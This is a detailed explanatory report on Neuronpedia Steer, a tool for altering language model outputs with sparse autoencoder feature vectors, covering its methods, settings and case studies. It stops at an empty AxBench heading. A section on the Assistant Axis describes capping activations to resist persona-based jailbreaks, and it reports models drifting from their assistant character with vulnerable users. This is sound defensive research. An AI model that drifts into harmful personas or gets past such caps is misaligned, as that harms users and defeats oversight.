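# Neuronpedia Steer: changing a language model's output with sparse autoencoder features

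## What the tool is and what it does to a model

Neuronpedia Steer is a free web tool for changing what a language model writes by altering the numbers the model computes as it writes. It is part of Neuronpedia, an open-source site for interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* describes the site as a public database of material from inside models, with tools that need no setup or graphics processor.

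The Steer page looks much like a chat window with two columns. According to *Steering*, Neuronpedia's documentation page for the tool, the visitor picks a model at the top left and then a feature, which is an internal direction that responds to something recognisable in text, such as cats or legal language. Each chosen feature has a slider for its strength. The visitor types a message at the bottom, and two replies to it appear. The default output, on the left, comes from the unmodified model, and the steered output, on the right, comes from the same model with the feature added. Nobody has retrained the model on the right or given it a hidden instruction, so apart from randomness in how models pick words, any difference between the replies comes from the added feature.

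### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, uses 768 numbers per token and has twelve layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running list the residual stream, and the numbers the model computes along the way its activations. Part of each layer, called attention, lets the calculation for one token use the activations of the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model converts the newest token's list into a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

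Activations are hard to read directly. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) explains that early researchers hoped each neuron, a single unit of the network, would stand for one thing. In practice, neurons are active for many unrelated things. A common explanation is that models represent concepts as directions, each spread over many numbers, and fit in more directions than they have numbers by letting the directions overlap slightly. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, builds on both parts of this explanation but treats them as hypotheses.

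### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small separate network that tries to pull these overlapping directions apart. Researchers run a large amount of text through the language model and record the activations at one point, for instance the residual stream halfway up. They then train the SAE to rebuild each record out of a few entries from a large dictionary. The entries are the features. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, takes the activations x and computes a value for every feature i:

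f_i(x) = ReLU(e_i · x + b_i)

Training sets the numbers e_i and b_i. ReLU replaces any negative result with zero, so a feature is either off or positive. The second half, the decoder, adds the features back together, each multiplied by its value:

x̂ = c + f_1(x)v_1 + f_2(x)v_2 + …

Here x̂ is the rebuilt version of x, and c is a constant offset. Each v_i is a feature vector, the direction in activation space for feature i, and is the part of the SAE that steering uses. Training penalises poor rebuilding and large feature values, and the second penalty keeps nearly all features at zero on any given token. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active per token on average, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals. The error term, x − x̂, is the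 part of x that the SAE fails to rebuild.

An SAE's features are not specified before training, so they start out with numbers but no names. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025), an illustrated explainer from Google, describes the usual way to name a feature, which is to collect the texts on which it is active and ask a language model what they have in common. The answer becomes the feature's label. According to *SAE Features*, an older Neuronpedia documentation page, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 wrote many of the site's labels, and users can vote on a label or add their own. A model-written label is a guess, sometimes a poor one, about the text a feature responds to, and is not based on what the model does when someone adds the feature.

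One Neuronpedia entry describes a feature from an SAE for the residual stream of GPT-2 Small at the input to layer 4. The SAE has 24,576 features, or 32 for each of the stream's 768 numbers. The entry lists the tokens whose scores the feature's vector raises most, starting with "steer", "steered", "steering" and "wheel".

### Adding a feature

Steering puts one of these vectors into the model's activations whether or not the text called for it. The tool's default method (it offers two others) is plain addition:

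x' = x + αv

In the formula, x is the activations at one layer, v is the feature vector and α is the strength. The next layer receives x' instead of x. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, a web article on steering Llama models with SAE features, has the same formula and directs newcomers to Neuronpedia to try steering.

For GPT-2 Small, the whole intervention is 768 small additions per token. It does not use the encoder. The tool needs only a vector of the right length for the right layer, so Neuronpedia also accepts vectors that users make by other means and upload. A negative strength subtracts the vector.

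The addition happens at a single layer, but every later layer reads the residual stream and adds to it, so all of them now work from x'. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, the write-up of a similar tool from an interpretability company, describes the same sequence for Llama 3 8B, in which the activations are changed at layer 19 and put back, and the remaining layers then run. Attention also carries the change forward, because the calculation for each new token draws on the altered activations of earlier ones. Once the altered scores produce a different token, that token becomes part of what the model reads next, so even the layers before the intervention process different text. A single unexpected word near the start can therefore change the rest of the reply.

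### Clamping

Addition puts in the same amount everywhere. Clamping holds a feature at a fixed value instead, and it does need the encoder, since the amount to add depends on how active the feature already is. Templeton and colleagues split the residual stream into the SAE's reconstruction and the error term. They set one feature in the reconstruction to a chosen value, left the error term as it was, added the two back together and ran the later layers on the result. They did this at every token position. If k is the chosen value, the decoder formula above gives

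x' = x + (k − f(x))v

Suppose a feature has the value 3 on one token and 0 on the next. Clamping it to 10 adds 7v to the first token and 10v to the second. Steering with a strength of 10 adds 10v to both, assuming strength and feature value are on the same scale. The two methods have the same effect when the conversation is unrelated to the feature, because f(x) is then zero throughout. They differ when the feature is already active, most clearly when someone wants to remove it. Clamping to zero subtracts exactly as much of the feature as the SAE found, while a negative strength subtracts a fixed amount even from tokens where the SAE found none. The tool's documentation loosely describes this subtraction with the word "removes".

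Keeping the error term is also optional. In the version Hussein and colleagues describe, the altered reconstruction replaces the original activations, so the model also loses whatever the SAE failed to capture. Addition avoids this loss because it changes x directly, without reconstructing it.

### Golden Gate Claude

The best-known case of feature steering used clamping. Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in pictures. When they clamped it to ten times its highest observed value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Their paper came out on 21 May 2024, and for 24 hours that same week Anthropic's public chat site offered a version of the model with this feature turned up. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that when asked how to spend ten dollars, the model recommended driving across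 the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it told of a car that could not wait to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic stressed that it had not produced the effect with a system prompt (standing instructions attached to every message) or further training.

Neuronpedia describes its tool as similar to Anthropic's demo, but usable with any feature on the site. That is a fair description of what the visitor sees, but the tool steers by addition by default, whereas Anthropic clamped the feature. Claude is also proprietary, and outsiders could use only one of its features, for one day. Neuronpedia hosts models whose weights anyone can download, and other groups trained and published most of the SAEs.

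### How the tool came about

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference work on the neurons of GPT-2 Small. For a while it was a game in which players explained what neurons respond to. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) reports that they wrote more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. But the game served one narrow research question, and in early 2024 Lin dropped it and turned the site towards SAE research, with direction from the researcher Joseph Bloom. *Announcing Neuronpedia*, the launch post for the new version, describes the team as "cautiously optimistic about SAEs" and the science as far from settled.

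Other software can run and steer the hosted models through an API from the same period. Neuronpedia dates it to March 2024 and calls it the world's first interpretability API. Goodfire later made much the same claim for its own service, Ember.

The number of SAE features on the site grew greatly in July 2024, when Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total. It covers every layer of the open models Gemma 2 2B and 9B (2B and 9B are their sizes in billions of parameters). Neuronpedia built the public demo, *Gemma Scope* (2024), which is still online as a beginner's introduction and uses the 2B model. On 31 March 2025 Lin published the code for the whole platform, so research groups can run their own copies, including steering, on private models.

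Neuronpedia added steering for a much bigger model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, on 22 November 2025. The announcement is in its update *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, first posted on 12 November, before steering was ready. The features come from an SAE that Goodfire trained at layer 50. Goodfire had deprecated its own steering demo and API by February 2026, according to a notice on its write-up.

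Since August 2026 the site has run on interp-engine, which Lin (2026) describes in *Introducing* as a program for reading and changing activations at close to normal generation speed. Lin says that it handles all of Neuronpedia's production work, including steering. He reports over forty times the throughput of Transformers, a standard open-source library for running such models, on one large model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The new software gives users higher request limits, longer replies and room for larger models.

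### Which models it can steer

Neuronpedia's homepage now lists more than forty models, though older write-ups of the tool mostly mention GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama. The list ranges from Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters, to much larger models such as Olmo 3 32B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It also includes several generations of Google's Gemma (2, 3 and 4) and Alibaba's Qwen. Steering works with chat and reasoning models as well as base models, which only continue a text.

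Visitors can steer only some of the models on that list. Steering requires the model to be running on a server, and Neuronpedia limits it to models with inference (running a trained model) enabled. Feature pages are stored data, which the site can show without running anything. For example, visitors can browse the features in Neuronpedia's *Gated SAE for Llama3-8B-Instruct*, but a notice on the page says that inference is not enabled and that anyone who wants it should contact the team.

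Availability can also differ between SAEs for the same model. Neuronpedia's *Llama3.1-8B* page offers a live search of residual-stream features, while its *Multi TopK SAE for Llama3.1-8B* page, which covers another group's SAEs, has displayed a notice that inference is off. A model that supports inference may still not support steering. When Neuronpedia added gpt-oss-20b in November 2025, inference worked, but steering was listed as still to come.

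Neuronpedia's pages explicitly document steering for Gemma 2 2B (base and chat versions), Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct is also used in a demo of the Assistant Axis, a single vector for how far a model has drifted from its usual assistant character. In that demo, the tool caps the model's activations instead of adding to them (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026, *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*). For other models, readers can check the model menu on the Steer page and the site's Available Resources page, which lists the models and SAEs that have inference.

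## Setting up a steered run: feature, layer, strength and other settings

After picking a model that supports steering, a visitor chooses what to add to it. The quickest way is to use a preset, a ready-made choice on the Steer page. A Demo button next to a preset opens a saved chat, so a newcomer can see a finished comparison before running one.

Users can search feature labels for a particular concept with Search Features. If they already know a feature's source and index, they can use Add Feature instead. Add Vector accepts the numbers of a new vector and requires an account. Each feature also has its own page, called a dashboard, with a Steer button beside the box for testing texts.

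Searching by label needs care because one feature can have several labels that disagree. Neuronpedia's dashboard for feature 1566 of a Gemma 2 2B SAE lists four. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's label mentions the Golden Gate in San Francisco, while the labels by GPT-4o mini and two Gemini models are about the word "Golden" in names, such as those of awards and sports teams. The tokens whose scores the feature raises most include "rod", "retriever" and the Arabic word for "gate". All three can follow "golden", which suggests the feature has more to do with the word than with the bridge.

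A run can combine several features, each at its own strength, and a Remove button takes one out. After the two replies appear, Share saves the chat and creates a link to it, and Reset starts over.

### How to read a source name

A feature's full identifier on Neuronpedia has three parts: the model, the source and the index. The source is usually an SAE, and its name packs in several facts. The documentation's main steering example uses gemma-2-2b, source 20-gemmascope-res-16k, index 3124. The source name breaks down like this:

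| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 20 | the layer, counting from 0 |
| gemmascope | the family of SAEs, here Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope (spelled with an e, not "gammascope") |
| res | the place in the model, here the residual stream; "att" stands for attention |
| 16k | the size of the dictionary, here 16,384 features |

Other families follow the pattern loosely. In 6-res-jb, "jb" stands for Joseph Bloom, and the name omits the dictionary size. The Goodfire SAE for Llama 3.3 70B is named 50-resid-post-gf.

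Choosing an SAE feature on the Steer page also sets the layer, so there is no separate layer control. Each SAE belongs to a single layer, and researchers usually release a set of them, according to Neuronpedia's older documentation page *Sparse Autoencoder*. Bloom's set for the residual stream of GPT-2 Small has twelve, one for each layer. Features are numbered separately in each SAE, so feature 3124 at layer 20 has no connection with feature 3124 at layer 19. To steer towards the same concept at another layer, a user has to find a different feature there.

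### Strength and the strength multiple

Besides the slider, users can adjust strength with Strength Multiple, an advanced setting that multiplies the strength of every selected feature by the same number. For example, a multiple of 3 raises two features from 10 and 20 to 30 and 60, which keeps the ratio between them the same.

The multiple is easy to overlook when copying someone else's run. In the documentation's example, the strength of feature 3124 is 38.5 and the multiple is 4, so the effective strength is

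38.5 × 4 = 154

and the tool adds 154v to the activations. A reader who copies the 38.5 but leaves the multiple at 1 adds only a quarter as much, and may conclude that the feature does nothing. Anyone who reports a result should therefore give both numbers.

### Settings that affect the comparison

Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At 0 the model always picks the most likely token, so any difference between the default and steered output should come from the steering. At higher temperatures the replies would vary from run to run even without steering, so one pair of replies is not enough to tell how much of the difference is due to the feature. But temperature 0 gives only one steered reply per prompt and strength, so it can't be used to measure how often an effect appears under normal sampling. The documentation's example uses 0.5.

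The seed is the number that starts the random choice of tokens. Running the same settings with the same seed gives the same output, so other people can check a result. The default and steered replies can still diverge under the same seed, because steering changes the scores and the same random draw can then pick a different token. To check whether an effect is more than luck, the user has to try several seeds, using the tool's Random Seed option.

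Tokens sets the maximum length of a reply. The example allows 48 tokens, or roughly two sentences. That may be enough to see whether a topic appears. But a steered reply can start well and become incoherent later, and a short limit will hide this.

Presence Penalty makes the model less likely to reuse tokens it has already written, and setting it to 0 turns it off. It is best left off when testing a strength, because too much steering often makes a model repeat itself, and the penalty can hide that repetition while the steering is still too strong.

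The last of these settings, Steer Special Tokens, controls whether the tool also changes the activations at special tokens, such as the markers that open the text and each speaker's turn. Special tokens make up a large part of a short chat. In a sample that Neuronpedia publishes with its Python library, the user's request for a one-sentence story is five words long, and the text before Gemma 2 2B's reply also contains four special tokens. Activations at these tokens can affect later ones through attention, so ticking the box may change a reply even if no other setting changes.

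### Three ways to apply the vector

The Method setting changes what the strength number means. In a toy example with only two numbers per token, the activations are x = (3, 4), the vector is v = (1, 0) and the strength is 5. The first number in x is the part along the vector, and the second is everything else.

Simple Additive, the default, adds 5v and gives (8, 4).

Orthogonal Decomp splits the activations into the part along the vector and the rest. According to Neuronpedia's documentation, it leaves the rest unchanged and multiplies the part along the vector by the strength, which gives (15, 4). A strength of 1 therefore changes nothing, and a strength of 0 removes the part along the vector. If the activations have no part along the vector, the method has no effect at any strength.

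Projection Cap limits how far the activations can reach along the vector. The documentation's wording is that they may not "go past the strength", which sounds like a ceiling. It also names this as the method behind the Assistant Axis, and there the limit is a floor. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, give the formula, which in this report's notation is

x' = x − v · min(x · v − τ, 0)

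Here x · v is the part of the activations along the vector (for a vector of length 1) and τ is the limit. In the toy case, x · v is 3 and τ is 5, so the minimum is −2. Subtracting −2v adds 2v, which gives (5, 4). If the activations had started at (7, 4), the minimum would have been 0 and they would have stayed the same. According to a footnote in the paper, replacing min with max turns the floor into a ceiling. With a ceiling of 5, (3, 4) stays the same and (7, 4) becomes (5, 4).

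Both descriptions can be right if the software stores the vector pointing the other way, since staying above 5 in one direction is the same as staying below −5 in the opposite one. The README for the paper's code, safety-research's *The Assistant Axis*, also refers to activations "exceeding a threshold", although its axis points towards the assistant and the danger is falling too low. For any other vector, a test at temperature 0 with a very large positive strength should show whether the strength acts as a ceiling, which leaves the reply unchanged, or a floor, which changes it drastically.

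The next table shows each method applied to three starting points at a strength of 5. The last row shows clamping for comparison, assuming the feature's value equals the first number.

| Method | x = (3, 4) | x = (0, 4) | x = (7, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Additive | (8, 4) | (5, 4) | (12, 4) |
| Orthogonal Decomp | (15, 4) | (0, 4) | (35, 4) |
| Projection Cap as a floor | (5, 4) | (5, 4) | (7, 4) |
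| Projection Cap as a ceiling | (3, 4) | (0, 4) | (5, 4) |
| Clamping to 5 (not one of the tool's methods) | (5, 4) | (5, 4) | (5, 4) |

Anthropic clamped a feature to make Golden Gate Claude, but none of the three methods does this. This matters most to people who want to suppress a feature. With Simple Additive and a strength of −5, for example, the activations (0, 4) become (−5, 4). Orthogonal Decomp with a strength of 0 avoids this overshoot, but because feature vectors overlap, it also deletes what other features contribute along the same direction.

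### The Assistant Axis demo

Neuronpedia and Anthropic launched a public demo of projection capping in January 2026. The demo uses a vector computed from average activations instead of one from an SAE. Lu and colleagues told three models, one of them Llama 3.3 70B, to play 275 roles such as editor, jester and ghost, and recorded each model's average activations in each role. They then subtracted the average over the roles from the average for ordinary assistant replies. The resulting vector points towards the model's usual assistant character.

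In simulated conversations, models tended to drift away from that end of the axis when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed the model about its own nature. The cap applies when the activations fall below a threshold. Lu and colleagues set the threshold at the 25th percentile of the values in 912,000 sampled replies, which is close to the average for an ordinary assistant reply. Capping one layer was not enough to be useful. For Llama 3.3 70B, the best setting capped layers 56 to 71, out of 80, at every token.

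The researchers tested the cap on 1,100 prompts designed to get harmful answers by giving the model a persona. It cut the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four benchmarks of general ability. Anthropic's summary gives a reduction of roughly 50%. The researchers chose the layers and the threshold based on results from these same tests, so the measured reduction may be somewhat too high.

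The demo page, *Assistant Axis* (Lu, 2026), shows the default Llama 3.3 70B next to a capped copy, with a scale that runs from role-play to assistant. It has three prepared conversations (Isolation, Sycophancy and Tax Fraud) and a free chat. The Isolation example refers to self-harm, which both Anthropic and Neuronpedia warn about. In the announcement, Chanin and colleagues invite users to try to break the capped model, which they describe as "not unbreakable of course".

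*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that cap thresholds set on English text for a different model, Qwen3-32B, do not transfer to other languages. If ordinary replies in a language already fall below the English threshold, the cap will alter them even when the model has not drifted.

Neuronpedia also hosts an Assistant vector that users can load into the normal Steer page. The vector is for layer 40 and has a default strength of 10 (Neuronpedia, *Assistant Vector for Llama 3.3 70 Instruct*, 2026). Adding it at that layer is a different intervention from the paper's cap on layers 56 to 71, so the test results above do not apply to it.

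### Custom vectors and default strengths

A common way to make a custom vector is to record activations on pairs of contrasting texts and take the difference. Another is to use a probe, a small classifier trained to detect something in the activations. The user uploads the vector and specifies its model, layer, hook and default strength. The vector then has its own dashboard and works in the tool like a feature.

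The hook is the exact point at which the software changes the activations, which the layer number alone does not specify. The Gemma Scope features at layer 20 use hook_resid_post, the residual stream after that layer has added its result. The documentation's sample vector, labelled "dinosaurs", is also for layer 20 of a Gemma 2 2B model, but it uses hook_resid_pre, the residual stream before the layer runs. Uploading a vector with the wrong hook applies the steering one layer too early or too late.

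With the dinosaur vector at its default strength of 44, the model answered the request for a one-sentence story with one about the last dinosaur. That strength does not carry over to other vectors. In Neuronpedia's collection for Gemma 2 9B from AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods, the vector for programming-related keywords has a default strength of 38.25, while the one for mentions of weddings has 75.5, almost twice as much (Neuronpedia, 2025). Both vectors use the same layer and hook, so where they enter the model cannot explain the difference.

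Strength has no fixed unit in the tool. Its effect depends on the length of the vector, the size of the activations it is added to and how sensitive the later layers are to that direction. Lu and colleagues scaled their steering vectors to the average length of the residual stream at the chosen layer to account for activation size. Neuronpedia's additive formula has no such step, so a slider value of 40 can have a large effect at one layer and a small one at another. A default strength is a reasonable starting point only for the vector it belongs to.

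### Using the API and keeping results

Everything so far also works from a program through the API, which has two endpoints (addresses that accept requests). /api/steer continues a text, and /api/steer-chat replies to chat messages. Both return the default and the steered output. A request contains the same settings as the web page, but the field names can be misleading. For example, "layer" takes the whole source name, not just a number. Uploading a vector requires an API key, which comes with a free account.

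Neuronpedia allows 240 steering requests per hour, enough to try eight strengths on ten prompts with three seeds each, which would be tedious by hand. The text of a request also serves as a record of the run, since it includes the model, source, index, strength, multiple, method and seed. The documentation's example omits the setting for special tokens, so anyone who publishes a similar request should state that setting separately.

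Neuronpedia stores steering results in its database to reduce the load on its graphics processors. When someone reloads or shares a page, the site can show the saved result without running the model again. Under Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025), other people cannot browse these results unless the user shares the link. A shared link therefore shows the result of the original run. To test whether the effect repeats, the reader has to enter the settings and run the model again, preferably with a new seed.

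## Finding a feature and a strength that work, and recognising failure

Neuronpedia's homepage illustrates the Steer tool with a cat feature, and the explainer by Hussein and colleagues also uses one. To try this on GPT-2 Small, a reader can start with feature 11598 at layer 6, which Neuronpedia lists with two labels, both about cats and kittens. In a successful run, cats appear in the steered output but not in the default output. Feature 2371 at layer 11 is riskier because one of its labels is about disasters and catastrophic events and another is about the word "cat", so it may respond to the letters rather than the animal.

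Capital letters are a clearer test because a short program can check for them. In *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, Xie (2025) steered the chat version of Gemma 2 9B at layer 31, using separate code rather than the web tool. Without steering or an instruction, no replies passed the check. With feature 14689 added, 81.61% passed, compared with 70.11% when the prompt asked for capitals instead. The test set had about 87 prompts, so the difference is ten replies.

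A search for "capital letters" would not find this feature. Its label is about rules and restrictions in user agreements, perhaps because legal text often has passages in capitals. Xie found it by recording which features were most active at the end of each prompt, with and without the instruction to use capitals, and keeping those that stood out only with the instruction. Xie found feature 12251 for German the same way. In most of the ten languages Xie tried, steering with SAE features worked about as well as steering with a vector made from average activations. Neuronpedia users can do a rough version of Xie's search by hand, since the site can run a text through a model and list the most active features.

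A fitting label doesn't guarantee success either. Steering with feature 5340, whose label mentions JSON (a data format), made the model produce JSON in 43.9% of replies, compared with 67.07% when the word "JSON" was added to the prompt. Some goals may have no single matching feature. Xie saw almost the same top features with and without an instruction to include a particular word.

A good side-by-side result shows that adding this vector at this strength changed this reply. It takes more runs to test whether the label is right and whether the effect extends to other prompts.

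### Choosing a strength

*The Eiffel Tower Llama* describes a 2025 attempt to make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as fixated on the Eiffel Tower as Golden Gate Claude was on the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers searched Neuronpedia for candidate features and read the texts that activated each one most strongly. They discarded features that seemed to be about Paris, towers in general or fragments such as "iff", which left 19. Only one of these, feature 21576, was at layer 15, near the middle of the model's 32 layers. Its highest recorded value was 4.77.

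They first tried it by hand on Neuronpedia, with these results:

| Prompt | Strength 8 | Strength 11 |
|---|---|---|
| "Who are you?" | The model describes itself as a large metal structure | Repetitive gibberish |
| "Give me some ideas for starting a business" | No obvious effect, perhaps a hint of French food and culture | A clear mention of the Eiffel Tower |

Neither strength works for both prompts. At strengths above 20, the model wrote gibberish almost every time. Anthropic had used five to ten times a feature's highest observed value, which would be about 25 to 50 here. The researchers could not explain why such high values worked on Claude.

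To look for a compromise, they tried a range of strengths on 50 prompts. Another language model, GPT-OSS, scored each reply 0, 1 or 2 for reference to the Eiffel Tower, instruction following and fluency. At low strengths, the replies were much like normal ones. In a narrow middle range, they began to mention the tower, but fluency and instruction following fell sharply. At higher strengths, the mentions stopped and the model wrote strings such as "E E E E E". A reply that never mentions the concept can therefore result from steering that is too strong or too weak.

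The best strength was about half the usual magnitude of the activation vector at that layer. In this model, that magnitude very roughly equals the layer number, so the estimate for layer 15 is about 7.5. The researchers also describe the best strength as about twice the feature's highest recorded value, which gives 9.5. Both estimates are close to the strengths that had worked when set by hand. The rule comes from one feature in one model and assumes a feature vector of magnitude 1, so for other features it only suggests where to start.

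### Scoring the replies

The researchers then tested the best strength on 400 prompts, allowing replies of up to 512 tokens. The steered model averaged 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for instruction following and 0.78 for fluency. They also used a system prompt to tell the unsteered model to mention the Eiffel Tower in every response. With this prompt, it scored 1.55 for fluency and 1.67 overall, compared with 0.44 overall for the steered model.

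An overall score of 0.44 may look like a mistake, since it is lower than all three averages. The score is a harmonic mean, which for three scores a, b and c is

3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

and counts as zero if any of the three is zero. Applied to the three averages, the formula gives about 1.0. But the researchers calculated the harmonic mean for each reply first and only then took the average. Suppose one reply scores 2, 2 and 0, and another scores 0, 2 and 2. The averages are 1, 2 and 1, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2, yet both replies have an overall score of zero.

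A reply with no zeros scores at least 1 overall, so an average of 0.44 means that at least 56% of the steered replies got a zero for leaving out the tower, ignoring the instruction or not being fluent.

Anyone choosing a strength by the ordinary average of the three scores would pick no steering at all, because the unsteered model's scores of about 0, 2 and 2 average 1.33, while the steered model's average only 1.05. A user who doesn't have a model to do the scoring can count how many replies are acceptable on all three points.

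Simple text checks can help too. The researchers measured the share of three-word sequences in a reply that were repeats, which had a strong negative correlation with fluency (−0.9). In short replies, a share above 0.2 usually indicated poor fluency, and the steered model averaged 0.27. Searching for "Eiffel" was less reliable because a reply can describe the tower without naming it. Its correlation with the concept score was only 0.45.

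### What improved the results

Clamping the feature produced more references to the tower than adding a fixed amount did, without harming fluency or instruction following. The researchers suspect that other features partly counteract the added vector, as in replies such as "I'm the Eiffel Tower. No, actually I'm not." They did not test this explanation. The AxBench tests on Gemma models, however, favoured addition over clamping. Projection Cap is the nearest equivalent to clamping on Neuronpedia, if it acts as a floor.

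Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.5 and adding a repetition penalty of 1.1 reduced repetition and improved fluency without reducing references to the tower. The value 1.1 does not carry over to the tool's Presence Penalty, because a repetition penalty is off at 1, whereas Presence Penalty is off at 0. Once a strength works without a penalty, adding a small penalty may improve the replies.

Using more features barely raised the overall score. The researchers had a program search for the best combination of strengths, first for two features and then for eight, spread over layers 11, 15, 19 and 23. Fluency and instruction following improved, but references to the tower became slightly less common. The features may have been redundant, since those at layers 15 and 19 were most active on several of the same texts. The search may also have missed the best combination, because the scores were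 very noisy.

According to the article, about 20% of prompts had at least one zero. This figure is presumably for the improved set-up, since the share was at least 56% with plain addition.

Xie instead dealt with repetition by reducing the strength as the reply went on. On maths problems, a constant strength of 600 made Gemma 2 2B write "Since Since Since". When Xie reduced the strength to about 1 within eight or nine tokens, the model solved 16.83% of GSM8K problems, up from 5.76% without steering. But adding the word "Since" to the prompt gave 16.38%, so the feature may have done little more than supply a useful first word. The Steer page has no setting for reducing the strength during a reply.

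### When the label and the effect do not match

Adjusting the strength will not help if the feature does something other than what its label suggests. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) looked for such cases in the base Llama 3.1 8B model, using SAEs available through Neuronpedia. They found more than 150 features across the model's 32 layers whose labels mention coffee.

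The paper calls the strength a steering coefficient and describes it in two ways. In the main text, the coefficient multiplies the SAE's existing output for the feature, and the result is added to that output. In the appendix, it multiplies the feature vector. A coefficient of 2 would triple the feature's value under the first description and add twice the feature vector under the second, so the coefficients below cannot be compared with the strengths in the Eiffel Tower study.

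Feature 9463 at layer 18, "mentions of coffee and related terms", works as its label suggests. The unsteered model continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita. The steered model still did so at a coefficient of 1, but at 2, 5 and 10 it wrote fluently about coffee. By 30 the output was a string of words such as "beans" and "grinder". The useful range for this feature and prompt was fairly wide. More abstract features can work too. With a feature for regret and sadness at a coefficient of 10, the model continued "The best thing that ever happened to me was" with "the day I lost my sight".

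Feature 30028 at layer 29 has the label "references to coffee", but it responds to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". At a coefficient of −20, a sentence about a funeral ended with a casket being lowered instead of a coffin. Positive coefficients would not have revealed the problem, because at 10 and 20 the feature produced fluent text about coffee. A feature labelled as about Morocco had a similar problem. It changed "Algeria" to "Morocco" in one reply, but made another focus on the morning, apparently because of the letters "mor". Typing words such as "coffin" or "morning" into the test box on a feature's dashboard is a quick way to catch this problem.

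A label can also be too narrow or too broad. At layer 18, the feature labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" is active after phrases like "cup of", even in "cup of poison". Steering with it changed the favourite drink to cold water at a coefficient of 5 and to wine at 10. Another feature at the same layer is labelled as being about coffee and its cultural significance, but steering with it at 30 produced a jumble of words about tea estates.

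In other cases, steering produced a related but wrong topic. The normal model completed "My favorite sport is" with baseball. With a tennis feature at a coefficient of 1, it wrote about soccer, and tennis appeared only at 2. A feature labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics" changed an example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin, and the example was still a robin at coefficients of 2, 5 and 10.

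The soccer reply may be due to chance, because Ronge and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5 and only one seed. Chance is a less likely explanation for the robin, which appeared at three strengths, although all three runs used the same seed and prompt.

The researchers chose these examples to show that failures are easy to find, and did not estimate how common failures are. They also used a frequency penalty, which discourages repetition. Without it, some features might break down at lower coefficients.

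### Early, middle and late layers

Three of the coffee features, at layers 6, 19 and 29, have exactly the same label, "references to coffee". Ronge and colleagues steered with each of them on the prompt "My favorite drink is":

| Coefficient | Layer 6 | Layer 19 | Layer 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Margarita, then coffee | Margarita | Margarita |
| 5 | Mostly the word "coffee" | Fluent text about coffee | Margarita |
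| 10 | A jumble of coffee words | Fluent text about coffee | Fluent text about coffee |
| 30 | Fragments of words | Repeated "beans" and "shops" | Fluent text about coffee |
| 50 | Gibberish | A jumble of coffee words | Gibberish |

As the coefficient rose, steering with the layer 6 feature went from having a slight effect to breaking the model's output, without producing a good reply at any coefficient shown. The layer 29 feature worked, but needed a higher coefficient than the layer 19 feature. These results roughly fit the researchers' impression, which they did not measure systematically, that steering is chaotic in early layers, works best in middle layers and has little influence in late ones.

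Part of the difference may come from the size of the activations. In the Eiffel Tower study, the activation vectors grew steadily longer from layer to layer, so the same strength made a much bigger change relative to the activations at layer 6 than at layer 29. If Ronge and colleagues also added a multiple of the feature vector, as their appendix indicates, a feature in a late layer that seems to do nothing may need a higher strength.

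A useful strength has to produce the intended change and leave the reply readable, so checking only that the model still works is not enough to establish a useful range. In 2024, Anthropic tested 29 features related to social bias and found that coefficients between −5 and 5 did little damage to the model's general abilities. Ronge and colleagues object that a feature with no effect at all would also pass such a test.

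### Symptoms and next steps

| Symptom | Likely causes | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | The strength is too low, the feature is in a late layer, or it affects something other than its label suggests | Check Strength Multiple, raise the strength in steps, then try a feature from a middle layer |
| Repetition or gibberish | The strength is too high, especially for an early layer | Lower the strength with Presence Penalty at 0, then try a lower temperature or a small penalty |
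| A related but wrong topic | The label is inaccurate, the strength is slightly too low or too high, or the change is due to chance | Run several seeds, try nearby strengths, and test the feature on words that share its letters or context |
| An effect on one prompt only | The useful range of strengths differs between prompts | Try several strengths on at least ten varied prompts and count the acceptable replies at each |

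## Testing how reliably feature steering works

A pair of default and steered replies from the Steer page is a single observation. If someone adds a cat feature and the first steered reply is about cats, the feature may still be unreliable. A feature that works on only one prompt in five would produce such a reply 20% of the time, and more often if the user tried several prompts and kept the best result. The pair is also weak evidence about side effects, since a reply about cats doesn't show whether the model can still do arithmetic. The default reply is generated without any instruction to talk about cats, so the comparison doesn't show whether such an instruction would have worked better than steering.

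### AxBench

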